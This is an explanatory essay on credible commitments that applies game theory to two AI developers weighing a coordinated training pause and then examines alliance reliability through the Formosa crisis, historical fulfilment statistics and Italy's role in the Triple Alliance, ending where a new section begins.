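# Credible commitments between distrustful allies and AI developers

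## Why a sincere promise may not be believed

In game theory and international relations, a commitment is a promise or threat about future conduct, meant to change what others do now. It is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it because doing so will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Credibility matters most where no court or government can make the parties keep their word. States are mostly in that position, and so are companies whose pledges to slow AI development are voluntary.

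Two frontier AI developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far) might each promise to delay its next training run if the other does too. Even if both are sincere, each may still start on schedule, because it has to decide before it can be sure the other will delay, and delaying alone would give the other a lead.

Real developers have come fairly close to this position. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed that the leading laboratories work out a coordinated pause in which each could verify that its rivals had stopped or slowed. A day earlier OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had argued that democratic governments should set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by September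 the heads of the two companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, publicly agreed that development needs to slow down. On 30 November Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

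A rival that reads these statements learns what the two companies say they want but still doesn't know what either will do in February. Each company is a nominal ally, meaning a party that has signed a treaty or made a public pledge but whose willingness to act on it is in doubt.

### Four reasons for doubt

Developer A has at least four separate reasons to doubt B's promise, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

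One reason A may doubt B's promise, even if B is completely honest, is that B may later have an incentive to defect. B promises in October because a joint delay suits it in October. By January, A's computers stand idle, and B could take the lead by starting its run. B did not lie, but its incentive to keep the promise has changed. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote that a deal needs a promise whenever it leaves either side any incentive to cheat. Two sides have a commitment problem when a deal they both prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot rule out doing so.

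B may also never have meant to delay. Doubt about such hidden intentions is a form of mistrust, which *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) defines as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. The paper distinguishes mistrust from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary did. In its example from ancient Greece, Sparta could be unsure whether the leaders of Athens really wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. Sparta could also misread a single Athenian move if a low-level commander acted more aggressively than his leaders wished.

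A may also doubt B's promise because A cannot see B's conduct. Cheating that nobody notices carries little penalty, so poor visibility strengthens every other temptation to cheat. Schelling gives the example of a man who sells his vote in a secret election. The buyer can't check the ballot, so he may have to agree to pay if his candidate wins, whichever way the seller voted. People who face this problem base the bargain on something they can observe, even when it is not what they care about. A slowdown in AI development poses the same problem, since the parties care about how capable the next model becomes, but outsiders can most easily see its release date. Errors can also compound. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call it a misunderstanding when B holds back, A misreads this as racing, and B, unaware that A misread it, takes A's response for unprovoked aggression.

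Finally, B may be unable to keep the promise, because those who make promises don't always control the conduct they promise. Schelling mentions a union that cannot bind itself to a no-strike pledge, and a contractor with no assets to pay damages. In foreign policy the worry is often about voters. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) reports that observers after 1945 feared the American public might balk at the human and financial costs of a new war, and that an elected president would then abandon commitments the country had made in good faith. Similarly, a chief executive who promises a delay has a board, investors and eventually a successor, any of whom may disagree.

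So if A somehow learned for certain that B's executives were sincere, it could rule out hidden intentions, but it would still have to ask what B will gain by January, whether anyone would notice a breach, and whether the people who made the promise will still be making the decisions.

### Giving up options

Schelling's answer to a doubtful promise is for the promiser to give up some of its own choices. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, and he stated it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

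In his main illustration, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows this, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says his limit is $16,000. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His claim about his limit is now true, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it. The bet improves his bargaining position because it makes him worse off if he pays more than $16,000.

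Schelling points out a weakness in this device. The seller can look for the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The strength of a commitment therefore depends on how hard it is to reach or persuade the people who could undo it.

For a promise to be believed, the other party to the deal must be able to enforce it. Textbooks of Schelling's time listed the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and Schelling observes that nobody will lend to a company that cannot be sued. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him. The kidnapper keeps the prisoner locked up because the prisoner would be free to go to the police once he was out, and the prisoner may search desperately for a way to give up that freedom. Schelling interprets some defence treaties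 similarly, suggesting that a strong state that signs one with a weak state may be giving up an embarrassing freedom to stay out of the war.

Developer A can rely more on developer B's promise if B can't easily take it back. But an unconditional, irrevocable promise to delay would be reckless, since B would be stuck with it if A then raced. B will want to promise restraint only on condition that A does the same, and that condition protects B only if B can tell whether A is meeting it.

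There is also a serious historical objection to self-binding. Scholars came to think that states actually bind themselves, by signing alliances that stake their reputation or by stationing small forces abroad whose deaths would compel them to fight. Drawing on the major crises and conflicts of the Cold War, Reiter argues that this is false. In his account, leaders dread being dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments and keep a way out. Schelling's logic could still hold, because Reiter disputes only how governments behave. But if he is right, designers of an agreement should expect the parties to resist the provisions that would make their promises most believable.

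### When the motives are known and trust still fails

Mistrust is easy to picture as ignorance about what the other side wants. The political scientist James Fearon showed that it needn't be. The puzzle in Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that war is costly, so under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Saying that nothing prevents war in a world without a central authority does not explain why rational leaders fail to find that settlement. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. (He allows a third, that some issues can't be divided, but thinks it weaker.)

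One reason is that a party may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's army was better than most Russians believed, and Japan's leaders were willing to compromise. Revealing the army's true strength would have helped the two governments reach a settlement, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a simple announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have undermined the plan.

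The other explanation is the commitment problem. Fearon isolates it by assuming that two states know each other's strength and motives perfectly. One of them is about to grow stronger.

Suppose, to illustrate his model, that the thing in dispute is worth 1 per year and that each side values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so owning all of it forever is worth 10. War lowers each side's total payoff by 1, and the winner gets everything from then on. The rising state would win a war today with a probability of 0.5, and a war next year or later with a probability of 0.7.

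- If they fight today, each expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4.
- If they split the prize evenly forever, each gets 5. Both prefer this to war.
- From next year, though, the declining state would expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war. The rising state can therefore demand 0.8 of the prize each year, and the other will accept the remaining 0.2, which is also worth 2.
- The most that the rising state can offer today is the entire prize for this year. The declining state would then have 1 now and something worth 2 from next year, or 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in all.

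Since 4 is more than 2.8, the declining state attacks today, although an even split would have left both better off. In general it attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. (The formula assumes that the later demand leaves the declining state at least a little of the prize.)

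The even split in this example fails because the rising state will be able to demand more next year and cannot credibly promise that it won't, even though nobody is secretly greedy or mistaken about anything. Fearon concludes that the lack of trust comes from the situation, "a structure of preferences and opportunities", which gives one party a reason to renege. He treats uncertainty about motives as a different mechanism and expects the two to aggravate each other in practice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to states competing to build AI far beyond human ability, and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

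### The two developers in numbers

The same distinction appears in a much smaller game. Each developer either restrains (delays its run) or races (starts it), and each must choose before seeing what the other has done. Suppose A values the four outcomes as follows, and B's values mirror A's.

| A's payoff | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is A's best outcome, better even than racing ahead of B, perhaps because A thinks an unsafe model could harm its own builder. A's worst outcome is to hold back while B races. A game in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will is called an assurance game. It is also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

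Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good for A when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

That threshold is high for two parties with so much in common. If each developer is 60 percent confident in the other, A's expected payoff is 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. B does the same, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back. An outside observer would see two companies that called for a slowdown and then sped up, and might well wrongly call both hypocrites.

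Acemoglu and Wolitzky solve the general version, in which some players are "normal", with payoffs ordered as in the table above, and others are "bad" and race whatever happens. They define mistrust as the probability that the other player is bad. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is possible only if neither player's mistrust exceeds 1/3. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A strongly doubts that B is. A's good reputation does not prevent a race, because A will race to protect itself and B, expecting this, will race too, even if B is normal.

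Low mistrust doesn't guarantee restraint either. If each developer expects the other to race, both race, even when neither is of the bad kind. Fearon thinks a small number of states could easily resolve a pure stag hunt by talking to each other. That seems right if the parties know they are in one, but the table gives some reason for caution about talk. A developer that plans to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival restrains, so it would announce a delay just as readily as a developer that intends to keep to one.

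Taking turns can help more than talk. Suppose A delays first and B can see it. If A races, B will race in reply and A gets 2, so A should delay whenever 4p is at least 2, where p is now the probability that B is normal. This lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2, but only if B reads A correctly. If B mistakes a real delay for racing one time in four, and races in response, the threshold returns to 2/3. With more frequent errors, A would do better not to go first. This follows from a general condition that Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive, and it means that even a developer with nothing to hide benefits when others can see what it is doing.

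### When more trust does not help

If the lead is worth more than either developer had thought, racing against a rival that restrains could be worth 5 to each instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| A's payoff | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 2 |

Restraint still brings 4p, but racing now brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is larger by 2 − p. Since p can't exceed 1, racing is always better by at least 1. In a single round, no degree of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint will race, because racing brings 5 and restraint brings 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation (4 each) to joint defection (2 each).

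Schelling used a game of this form to illustrate the promise. Letting one side go first doesn't solve the problem, because the side that moves second then has an incentive to cheat. At least one party must be able to bind itself so that the other can safely go first, and both must be bound if they have to move at the same time. In Fearon's version, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers a quiet life for both to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings can sometimes make promises credible without an enforcer, but hardly in this case, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once is killed.

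The change from one game to the other is more gradual than it looks in the tables. If t is the payoff for racing while the other developer restrains itself, and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint requires a confidence of 2/(6 − t) that the other will restrain itself too. This is 67 percent at t = 3, 80 percent at 3.5, and about 95 percent at 3.9. At t = 4 a developer must be certain, and above 4 even certainty isn't enough. Two developers with t just below 4 therefore both want the joint slowdown but will almost never achieve it on trust alone.

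Neither developer can be sure which table describes its rival. If A has the first table and B has the second, B will certainly race, so A has to estimate B's payoffs to judge whether B's promise is honest. Models of the AI race are attempts to work out which payoffs are realistic. The two tables call for different remedies.

In the assurance game, each developer already wants to restrain if the other does, so evidence that changes their beliefs about each other can be enough. This could be an inspection, or an act that only a developer with the first table would be willing to perform. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that such costly signals can reassure if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Such reassurance does not help two developers who both have the second table. If they opened their books and convinced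 each other completely, each would still know that racing yields a payoff of 5.

The second table requires a change in the payoffs themselves, such as a penalty for racing. If a developer loses 2 only when it races while the other restrains, its payoff falls from 5 to 3. That restores the first table and its threshold of 2/3, so the parties would still have to reassure each other. If anyone who races loses more than 2, whatever the other does, restraint is the better choice at every level of trust. Somebody must be able to detect the racing and impose the loss. If nobody can, the parties can sometimes destroy the temptation instead. Schelling remarks that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin it for military purposes.

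## Loyalty and reliability among allies

A government that cannot see an ally's payoffs can still look at how the ally has treated others, since an ally that deserted one partner may desert another. President Lyndon Johnson made a strong version of this argument when he claimed that, if the United States had to leave Vietnam in defeat, "no nation can ever again have the same confidence in American promise".

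The political scientist Iain Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, finds the same reasoning in deterrence theory, the study of how threats prevent attacks, and in present-day warnings about Taiwan. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Allies watch how a state treats its other allies.
2. They always want to see loyalty, meaning that the state stands by a partner whatever its own interest in the matter.
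3. They take what they see as evidence of the state's character, so they expect similar treatment themselves.
4. Once a state has deserted one ally, the others will therefore doubt it, and its adversaries will treat its remaining promises as cheap talk.
5. It must therefore honour every commitment, including those where it has almost nothing at stake.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two theorists of bargaining between states, compared loyalty to credit, which a state can build up by supporting its allies and draw on later. On this view, fighting a war over a worthless island can be worthwhile if it shows loyalty to an ally.

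Henry agrees that allies watch each other, and that what happens in one alliance can affect another. But he denies that they always want loyalty, and he doesn't think they are judging character.

### What allies want

If enemies attack two of a state's allies at once and it has the forces to save only one, each ally will want it to desert the other. If one ally has a territorial dispute that could grow into a major war, a second ally may fear that war far more than a concession by the first, and will then want the state to hold back. Something like this happened in the Korean War. European governments at first welcomed the American decision to defend South Korea, but later worried that the United States would use up its strength in an unimportant place or set off a third world war.

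According to Henry, allies want reliability. A state is reliable when its partner can expect it to act as needed because their interests coincide. The two states have to agree on how much each interest matters and how to pursue it, since an ally with the right goals but reckless methods is still dangerous.

A state's reliability depends on who is judging it. If it goes to war for a reckless ally, a second ally that fears the war will think it less reliable, while a third that wants the enemy weakened will think it more reliable. Reliability also depends on the issue. A state's refusal to back an ally in a fight that the ally started is weak evidence of whether it would defend that ally against an unprovoked attack. Similarly, an AI developer that broke a promise to its investors to keep to a delay agreed with its rivals would be disloyal to the investors but give the rivals more reason to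 rely on it.

Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel challenge the belief that weaker allies value their patron's wars elsewhere as proof that it would fight for them too (Henke, 2019, *Article Review 112 on "Divided Priorities"*). Even Johnson's own example is doubtful, because Asian and European allies reacted differently to the war in Vietnam.

### The Formosa crisis of 1954–55

Henry tested his argument using American and Australian archives on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis. After losing the Chinese civil war, the Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek held Formosa (now Taiwan) and several small islands close to the mainland, more than 100 miles from Formosa. On 3 September 1954, Communist China shelled one of these islands, Quemoy. The United States had never publicly promised to defend Quemoy, but it had encouraged and helped the Nationalists to defend it.

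American leaders' reasoning followed the five steps almost exactly. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the United States should help hold Quemoy even if that did little for the defence of Formosa. He told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that stopping an all-out assault might take atomic weapons as a last resort. President Eisenhower called Quemoy "not really important except psychologically". Both men feared that a retreat would shake Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

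Britain suggested that the Nationalists leave the islands, and worked with New Zealand on a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations, partly to restrain the Americans. If allies always want loyalty, they should have urged Washington to stand firm instead. In January 1955, after attacks on other islands further north, Eisenhower planned to evacuate Nationalist troops from the Tachen Islands and publicly guarantee Quemoy in return. The British objected, and Washington kept the guarantee secret. Chiang had expected a public guarantee, and at first refused to evacuate.

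In March Dulles and Eisenhower began to talk openly of using nuclear weapons much like conventional ones. Eden told the House of Commons that the Nationalists should withdraw from the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. The Canadians told Dulles that if the United States used nuclear weapons, Canada would not fight alongside it.

| Ally | Main concern | What it wanted from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and New Zealand | War with China | A ceasefire and a Nationalist withdrawal from the islands |
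| Australia | War with China | A withdrawal, perhaps in exchange for a wider alliance to protect Formosa |
| Canada | Nuclear war | No war over the islands |
| Japan | American bases drawing it into the war | Peace, even if the islands fell |
| Philippines | American retreat from Asia | Defence of the islands |
| South Korea | Losing a chance to restart the Korean War | A firm stand, preferably leading to a wider war |

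Dulles kept citing Japan as a reason to stand firm, but his ambassador in Tokyo reported that if the islands fell because the United States stood aside, the Japanese would probably be relieved and might even praise it.

In late March a survey found that subversion on Formosa was under control, which weakened the argument that losing the islands would bring down Chiang's government. Eisenhower then decided not to defend the islands. He offered to station a division of Marines on Formosa and partially blockade the Chinese coast if Chiang withdrew, but Chiang refused. The crisis ended only when the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered direct talks in late April.

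Five of the seven allies therefore wanted less loyalty to Taipei. This is good evidence that allies don't always want loyalty, particularly since American officials were so sure that they did. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a desertion, because the United States never stood by while the islands fell. Henry accepts that one case cannot establish a general rule.

The Philippine case also fits Henry's argument poorly. A presidential adviser in Manila warned that failing to defend Quemoy and Matsu would lead to an American withdrawal from Formosa and then from the Philippines. Henry thinks Filipinos wanted a firm stand because they overestimated the importance of the islands and underestimated the risk of a world war. That may explain what they wanted, but they still judged their own safety by how the United States treated another ally, much as deterrence theory predicts.

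Allies' reactions also depend on what is at stake. Japan feared war over the islands but would have approved of defending Formosa itself. Henry suggests that in a future crisis over Taiwan, Japan might press for a firm response while other allies urge restraint. In his later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, he likewise argues that allies' reactions depend on whether they fear escalation more than the consequences of desertion.

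### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally can fail its partner by being too timid or too aggressive. Snyder used "abandonment" for the fear that an ally will desert and "entrapment" for the fear that it will draw its partner into its own quarrel.

States fear both being deserted by an ally and being drawn into its wars, and the usual way of reducing one fear increases the other. A state that worries about desertion can make firmer promises to its ally and support it in more disputes. The ally may then act more boldly, and the state will find it harder to stay out of any resulting war. If the state keeps its distance to avoid this, its ally may begin to doubt it and look for protection elsewhere.

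The United States had long refused Chiang a defence treaty because it feared he would drag it into a war with the mainland. When it signed one in December 1954, it eased his fear of abandonment but raised its own risk of entrapment, so it also obtained his secret promise not to attack Communist China without American approval. The British and New Zealanders, who did not know how far the treaty would commit the United States, became more worried about war and held back their ceasefire resolution.

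Japan feared first that American forces would leave and later that they would draw it into a war. Alarmed by the American withdrawal from Korea and wavering support for Chiang, it sent a secret delegation to Washington in May 1950 to say that it wanted the forces to stay after the occupation ended. The treaty signed the following year let the United States use its bases in Japan, without asking Tokyo, for any purpose it judged relevant to the security of the Far East. By 1955 those bases threatened to involve Japan in a war over Quemoy. Japan soon moved to renegotiate the treaty, and the 1960 version sharply reduced American freedom to act.

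Alliances don't always make entrapment more likely, though. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that allies can give American leaders a second opinion on a proposed war and political cover when they decide to stay out. British pressure over Quemoy worked roughly this way. But Britain was a close and valuable ally, whereas South Korea and the Philippines had no alternative to the American alliance and could do little except complain.

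Two states with identical interests would have neither fear. When interests differ, a stronger promise helps only if the partner also knows the limits of that promise.

### Whether past conduct sticks

A review in Small Wars Journal (2026) defines a reputation for resolve as what others believe, from an actor's past behaviour, about its willingness to stand firm and face costs. Jonathan Mercer, the best-known sceptic about reputation, argues that observers explain behaviour differently depending on whether they like it. When an ally does what they wanted, they attribute it to circumstances and draw no conclusion about what it will do next. When it does something unwelcome, they blame its character, although they don't always expect it to do the same again. If so, a state that fights to look loyal does not gain a reputation for loyalty. Daryl Press similarly argues that leaders judge whether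 a threat is credible by interests and capabilities more than by past behaviour.

Henry finds mixed evidence for Mercer's theory in the Formosa crisis. As Mercer would predict, South Korea and the Philippines were not reassured by the new treaty or the nuclear threats, and they took American caution as a sign of worse to come. The other five allies saw American support for Chiang and expected more of it, which Henry counts against Mercer. But those five did not want the United States to support Chiang, so Mercer's psychological theory might still fit the evidence if he dropped the assumption that allies always welcome loyalty.

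Later statistical work has found that past conduct matters. Narang and LeVeck (2019) survey this research in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* and report Douglas Gibler's finding that states that honour their alliances are more likely to find allies later. Mark Crescenzi and his co-authors modelled how governments search for partners and tested the model on historical treaty data. They found that past violations, whose effect they modelled as fading with time, influence the chance of forming new alliances. According to PoliSciData's summary, reputation had an effect distinct from the immediate strategic reasons for choosing a partner.

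Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to the sceptics that by the time a crisis begins, governments have already included what they learned from past conduct in their general view of each other's interests. A historian reading documents from the crisis will therefore find leaders discussing interests and may wrongly conclude that reputation played no part. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found a statistical link between a state's past behaviour in disputes and the chance that others will challenge it later.

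These results count strongly against the claim that other governments learn nothing from a state's past conduct, but they don't show that governments infer a fixed character from it. A state that broke a treaty because it cared little about a region probably still cares little about that region, and a potential partner there would be wise to avoid it for that reason alone. The findings on alliances also concern whom states choose as new partners, whereas Johnson predicted that existing partners everywhere would lose confidence.

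Many governments accept allies with a bad record. Narang and LeVeck compare this to investment and find that states spread the risk. States tend to place unreliable allies in alliances with several members, and a state that has a two-party alliance with an unreliable partner tends to sign more such alliances with others. If an ally fails to help in 40 percent of wars, a state with no other ally will fight those wars alone. With two such allies whose failures are unrelated, it will fight alone in 16 percent of wars. The benefit is smaller if the same event would make both allies default, as a regional crisis easily could.

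### How often allies keep their word in war

Several scholars have counted how often allies honored their commitments in war. Alan Sabrosky made one of the first counts in 1980. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) looked more closely at what each treaty required. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended that approach into the twenty-first century, and *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) produced new estimates from updated data.

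| Count | Period | Alliances honoured in war |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | About two-thirds |

The figure for Sabrosky comes from *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The report gives 27 percent in its text and 20 percent in a footnote.

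The first two rows differ mostly because the studies defined a promise differently. Early studies measured whether states joined their allies in war. But some treaties promise only consultation or neutrality, and a state that stays neutral under a neutrality treaty has kept its word. Leeds and colleagues also checked whether the treaty covered that kind of war. For example, the American obligation under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization applied only to communist aggression. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, that treaty did not require the United States to help Pakistan, although a separate agreement between the United States and Pakistan did.

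The period covered explains much of the later fall to 50 percent. Storm counts 59 tests of defence alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onwards. Her percentages imply that allies honoured 36 of the earlier commitments (61 percent) and 6 of the later ones (14 percent). With so few cases, a single war can change the result considerably, because each alliance it activates counts separately. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with several members, but they trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

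The American record depends heavily on how cases are coded. According to Storm, the data contain no case since 1945 in which the United States fulfilled a defence commitment. She excludes cases where it had no obligation, which leaves five. Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. The other three were the 1971 war and the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958.

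So the restraint that five allies welcomed in 1955 counts as a broken promise in these statistics. A state counts as having joined a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. Arms, bases and diplomatic support do not count, even if they help end the crisis before the ally has to fight. The data also leave out attacks by non-state groups, so they exclude the only time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

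### The alliances that nobody attacks

A more basic problem is that all of these percentages describe only alliances that went through a war, and an attacker has good reason to pick a target whose allies look unlikely to help.

Suppose there are 100 alliances, and members would honour 80 of them if war came. Potential attackers can't tell exactly which, but they guess fairly well. They attack members of 4 of the 80 reliable alliances and 10 of the 20 unreliable ones. Allies therefore keep their word in 4 of 14 wars, or 29 percent, although 80 percent of the alliances were reliable. If attackers could always identify the unreliable alliances and attacked only their members, the figure would be zero.

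*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* looks for this pattern in disputes from 1816 to 2000. It treats a large change in an ally's military strength as a visible sign that the alliance may no longer hold, because a state that has become much stronger or weaker may value the commitment less. Its results are consistent with the idea that such changes encourage the enemies of that state's allies.

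Selection may have become more severe over time. By Storm's count, war tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. She argues that an alliance that deters attack should count as reliable. That seems right in principle, but peace alone does not prove deterrence, because some alliances have never had an enemy that wanted to attack. She also proposes counting every kind of assistance as fulfilment. This would capture help that the present data miss, but it would also let a government that had promised to fight claim that it had kept its promise by sending only rifles.

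Another kind of selection pushes the percentages up. Governments choose what to promise, and if they avoid commitments they don't expect to keep, a high rate of fulfilment partly reflects cautious treaty wording. The percentage of past promises kept is therefore a poor guide to whether governments will keep a new, more demanding one.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

Those who expect democracies to be more reliable allies usually argue that democratic leaders have more to lose by breaking a treaty, since voters and opponents can hold them to what they signed. Leeds (2003) found some support for this in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, using data from 1816 to 1944. States without democratic governments were more likely to violate their alliances. So were major powers, which she argues also have less to lose by breaking their word.

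Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued instead that democracies may be less reliable allies, because a government that answers to changing majorities can find it hard to keep a predecessor's promise. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler attribute reliability to a state's strategic surroundings and its opportunities to renege, rather than to its domestic institutions. They ask why, if shared democracy makes allies dependable, the NATO members most vulnerable to Russia are also the most sceptical that the alliance would defend them.

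The selection problem makes this dispute hard to settle. Storm cites work by Raymond Kuo showing that alliances that never face war tend to have more democratic members and more trade among them, which both usually accompany less conflict. If so, democracies have had fewer occasions to break their promises, and the occasions they did have may not be typical. Part of their good record might come from having peaceful neighbours. Enemies may also have left them alone because their alliances looked solid, in which case the existing counts understate how reliable they are.

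Leeds's other main result, which applies to both kinds of government, is that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted that it would fail to honour an alliance. The finding about power fits Fearon's argument about shifting power. An ally that has grown much stronger or weaker since it signed is therefore worth reassessing, even if it has kept every promise so far.

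## Three alliances whose members distrusted one another

Statistics on alliances record whether a state fought, but not how its partners handled their doubts beforehand. This section looks more closely at Italy's alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1915, China's with the Soviet Union after 1950, and NATO since the start of 2025. For each, it covers what the members had promised, why they doubted each other, what they did about it, and whether the agreement changed anyone's conduct.

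### Italy in the Triple Alliance

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy signed the Triple Alliance on 20 May 1882 and renewed it several times, the last in 1912. It required members to fight for one another only in certain cases. According to the English text in "The World and Japan" Database, Germany and Austria-Hungary had to help Italy with all their forces if France attacked it "without direct provocation", and Italy had to do the same for Germany. If two or more outside great powers attacked a member without direct provocation, all three had to fight. Italy therefore did not have to fight for Austria-Hungary if Russia alone attacked it. If an ally started a war to protect its own security, Italy owed it only benevolent neutrality, which meant staying out of the war while favouring that ally.

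Italy's partners had good reason to distrust it, because Austria-Hungary ruled Italian-speaking lands around Trento and Trieste that Italian nationalists wanted. According to *Triple Alliance, 20 May 1882*, an online edition of the treaty, the alliance was partly a way to stop Italy from going to war with Austria-Hungary.

Italy was also improving its relations with France, the country that the alliance obliged it to fight. The Auckland Star's *Italy and Tripoli* (1902) reported that the Italian foreign minister, Giulio Prinetti, told parliament in May that Italy would renew the alliance, but that the alliance had lost much of its weight since Italy's agreement with France over the Mediterranean. *The Triple Alliance*, a press cable from Paris, reported that the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, told deputies in July that Italy's assurances had convinced France that the alliance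 would never threaten it.

On 1 November 1902, Prinetti and the French ambassador in Rome exchanged secret letters. The Manawatu Standard's *A Franco-Italian Agreement* (1920) gave the terms after they appeared in a collection of official documents. Italy would stay strictly neutral if one or more powers attacked France, or if "direct provocation" compelled France to declare war. The next day the two men exchanged further letters to define "direct".

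| How a Franco-German war starts | What Italy owed Germany | What Italy owed France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks without direct provocation | War against France | Nothing |
| Germany attacks France | At most benevolent neutrality | Strict neutrality |
| France declares war after direct provocation | No duty to fight | Strict neutrality |

As written, these duties hardly conflicted, because Italy had promised to fight France only in the one case that the letters left open. But which duty applied depended on who had provoked whom, and Italy would be the judge. Since both sides in a war usually claim they were provoked, Germany could count on Italian troops only if Italy wanted to send them when war came.

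In 1902 Italy received assurances about Libya, which it hoped to acquire, from Britain and Russia as well as France. Salvemini lists them in *La politica estera italiana dal 1871 al 1915* and remarks that none was given without something in return. Britain gave its promise on the understanding that Italy had not made, and would not make, any arrangements hostile to British interests in the Mediterranean.

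Italy's allies tried to get firmer commitments from it. The 1882 treaty contained no military details, but in 1888 Italy agreed to send six army corps and three cavalry divisions to the Rhine if war broke out, according to *La neutralità 1914-1915* (2014), the proceedings of a conference on Italian neutrality. Austria-Hungary made separate agreements with Italy about the Balkans in 1900–01 and 1909. During the Libyan question, Salvemini recounts, Italy's partners complained of its "see-saw policy" between the two camps and offered warmer relations if it cooled its friendship with the other side. They still renewed the alliance, which was probably sensible because a neutral Italy was far better for Austria-Hungary than a hostile one.

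In the summer of 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and France. Italy stayed out, arguing that the alliance was defensive and its allies had taken the offensive. Romania, which had its own treaty with them, officially gave the same reason, according to the encyclopedia article *Triple Alliance (1882)*. Leeds and her co-authors look at what each treaty actually required, and by that standard it is hard to call Italy's neutrality a violation. The alliance treaty already allowed Italy to stay neutral, so it did not need the letters to France.

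Italy's next move is much harder to defend. On 26 April 1915 it signed the Treaty of London with Britain, France and Russia. The official record, UK Parliament's *Agreement between Great Britain, France, Russia and Italy*, describes a deal for Italian naval and military co-operation in the war, with "certain Territorial and other arrangements". Much of the territory belonged to Austria-Hungary. Italy did not leave the Triple Alliance until 3 May, so it belonged to both sides for a week, although the 1882 treaty forbade any engagement directed against an ally. It declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May.

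The alliance never brought Italy into a war on Germany's side. It may have helped keep Italy and Austria-Hungary at peace for more than thirty years, though nobody can tell how much of that peace was due to the treaty.

### Buying an ally away

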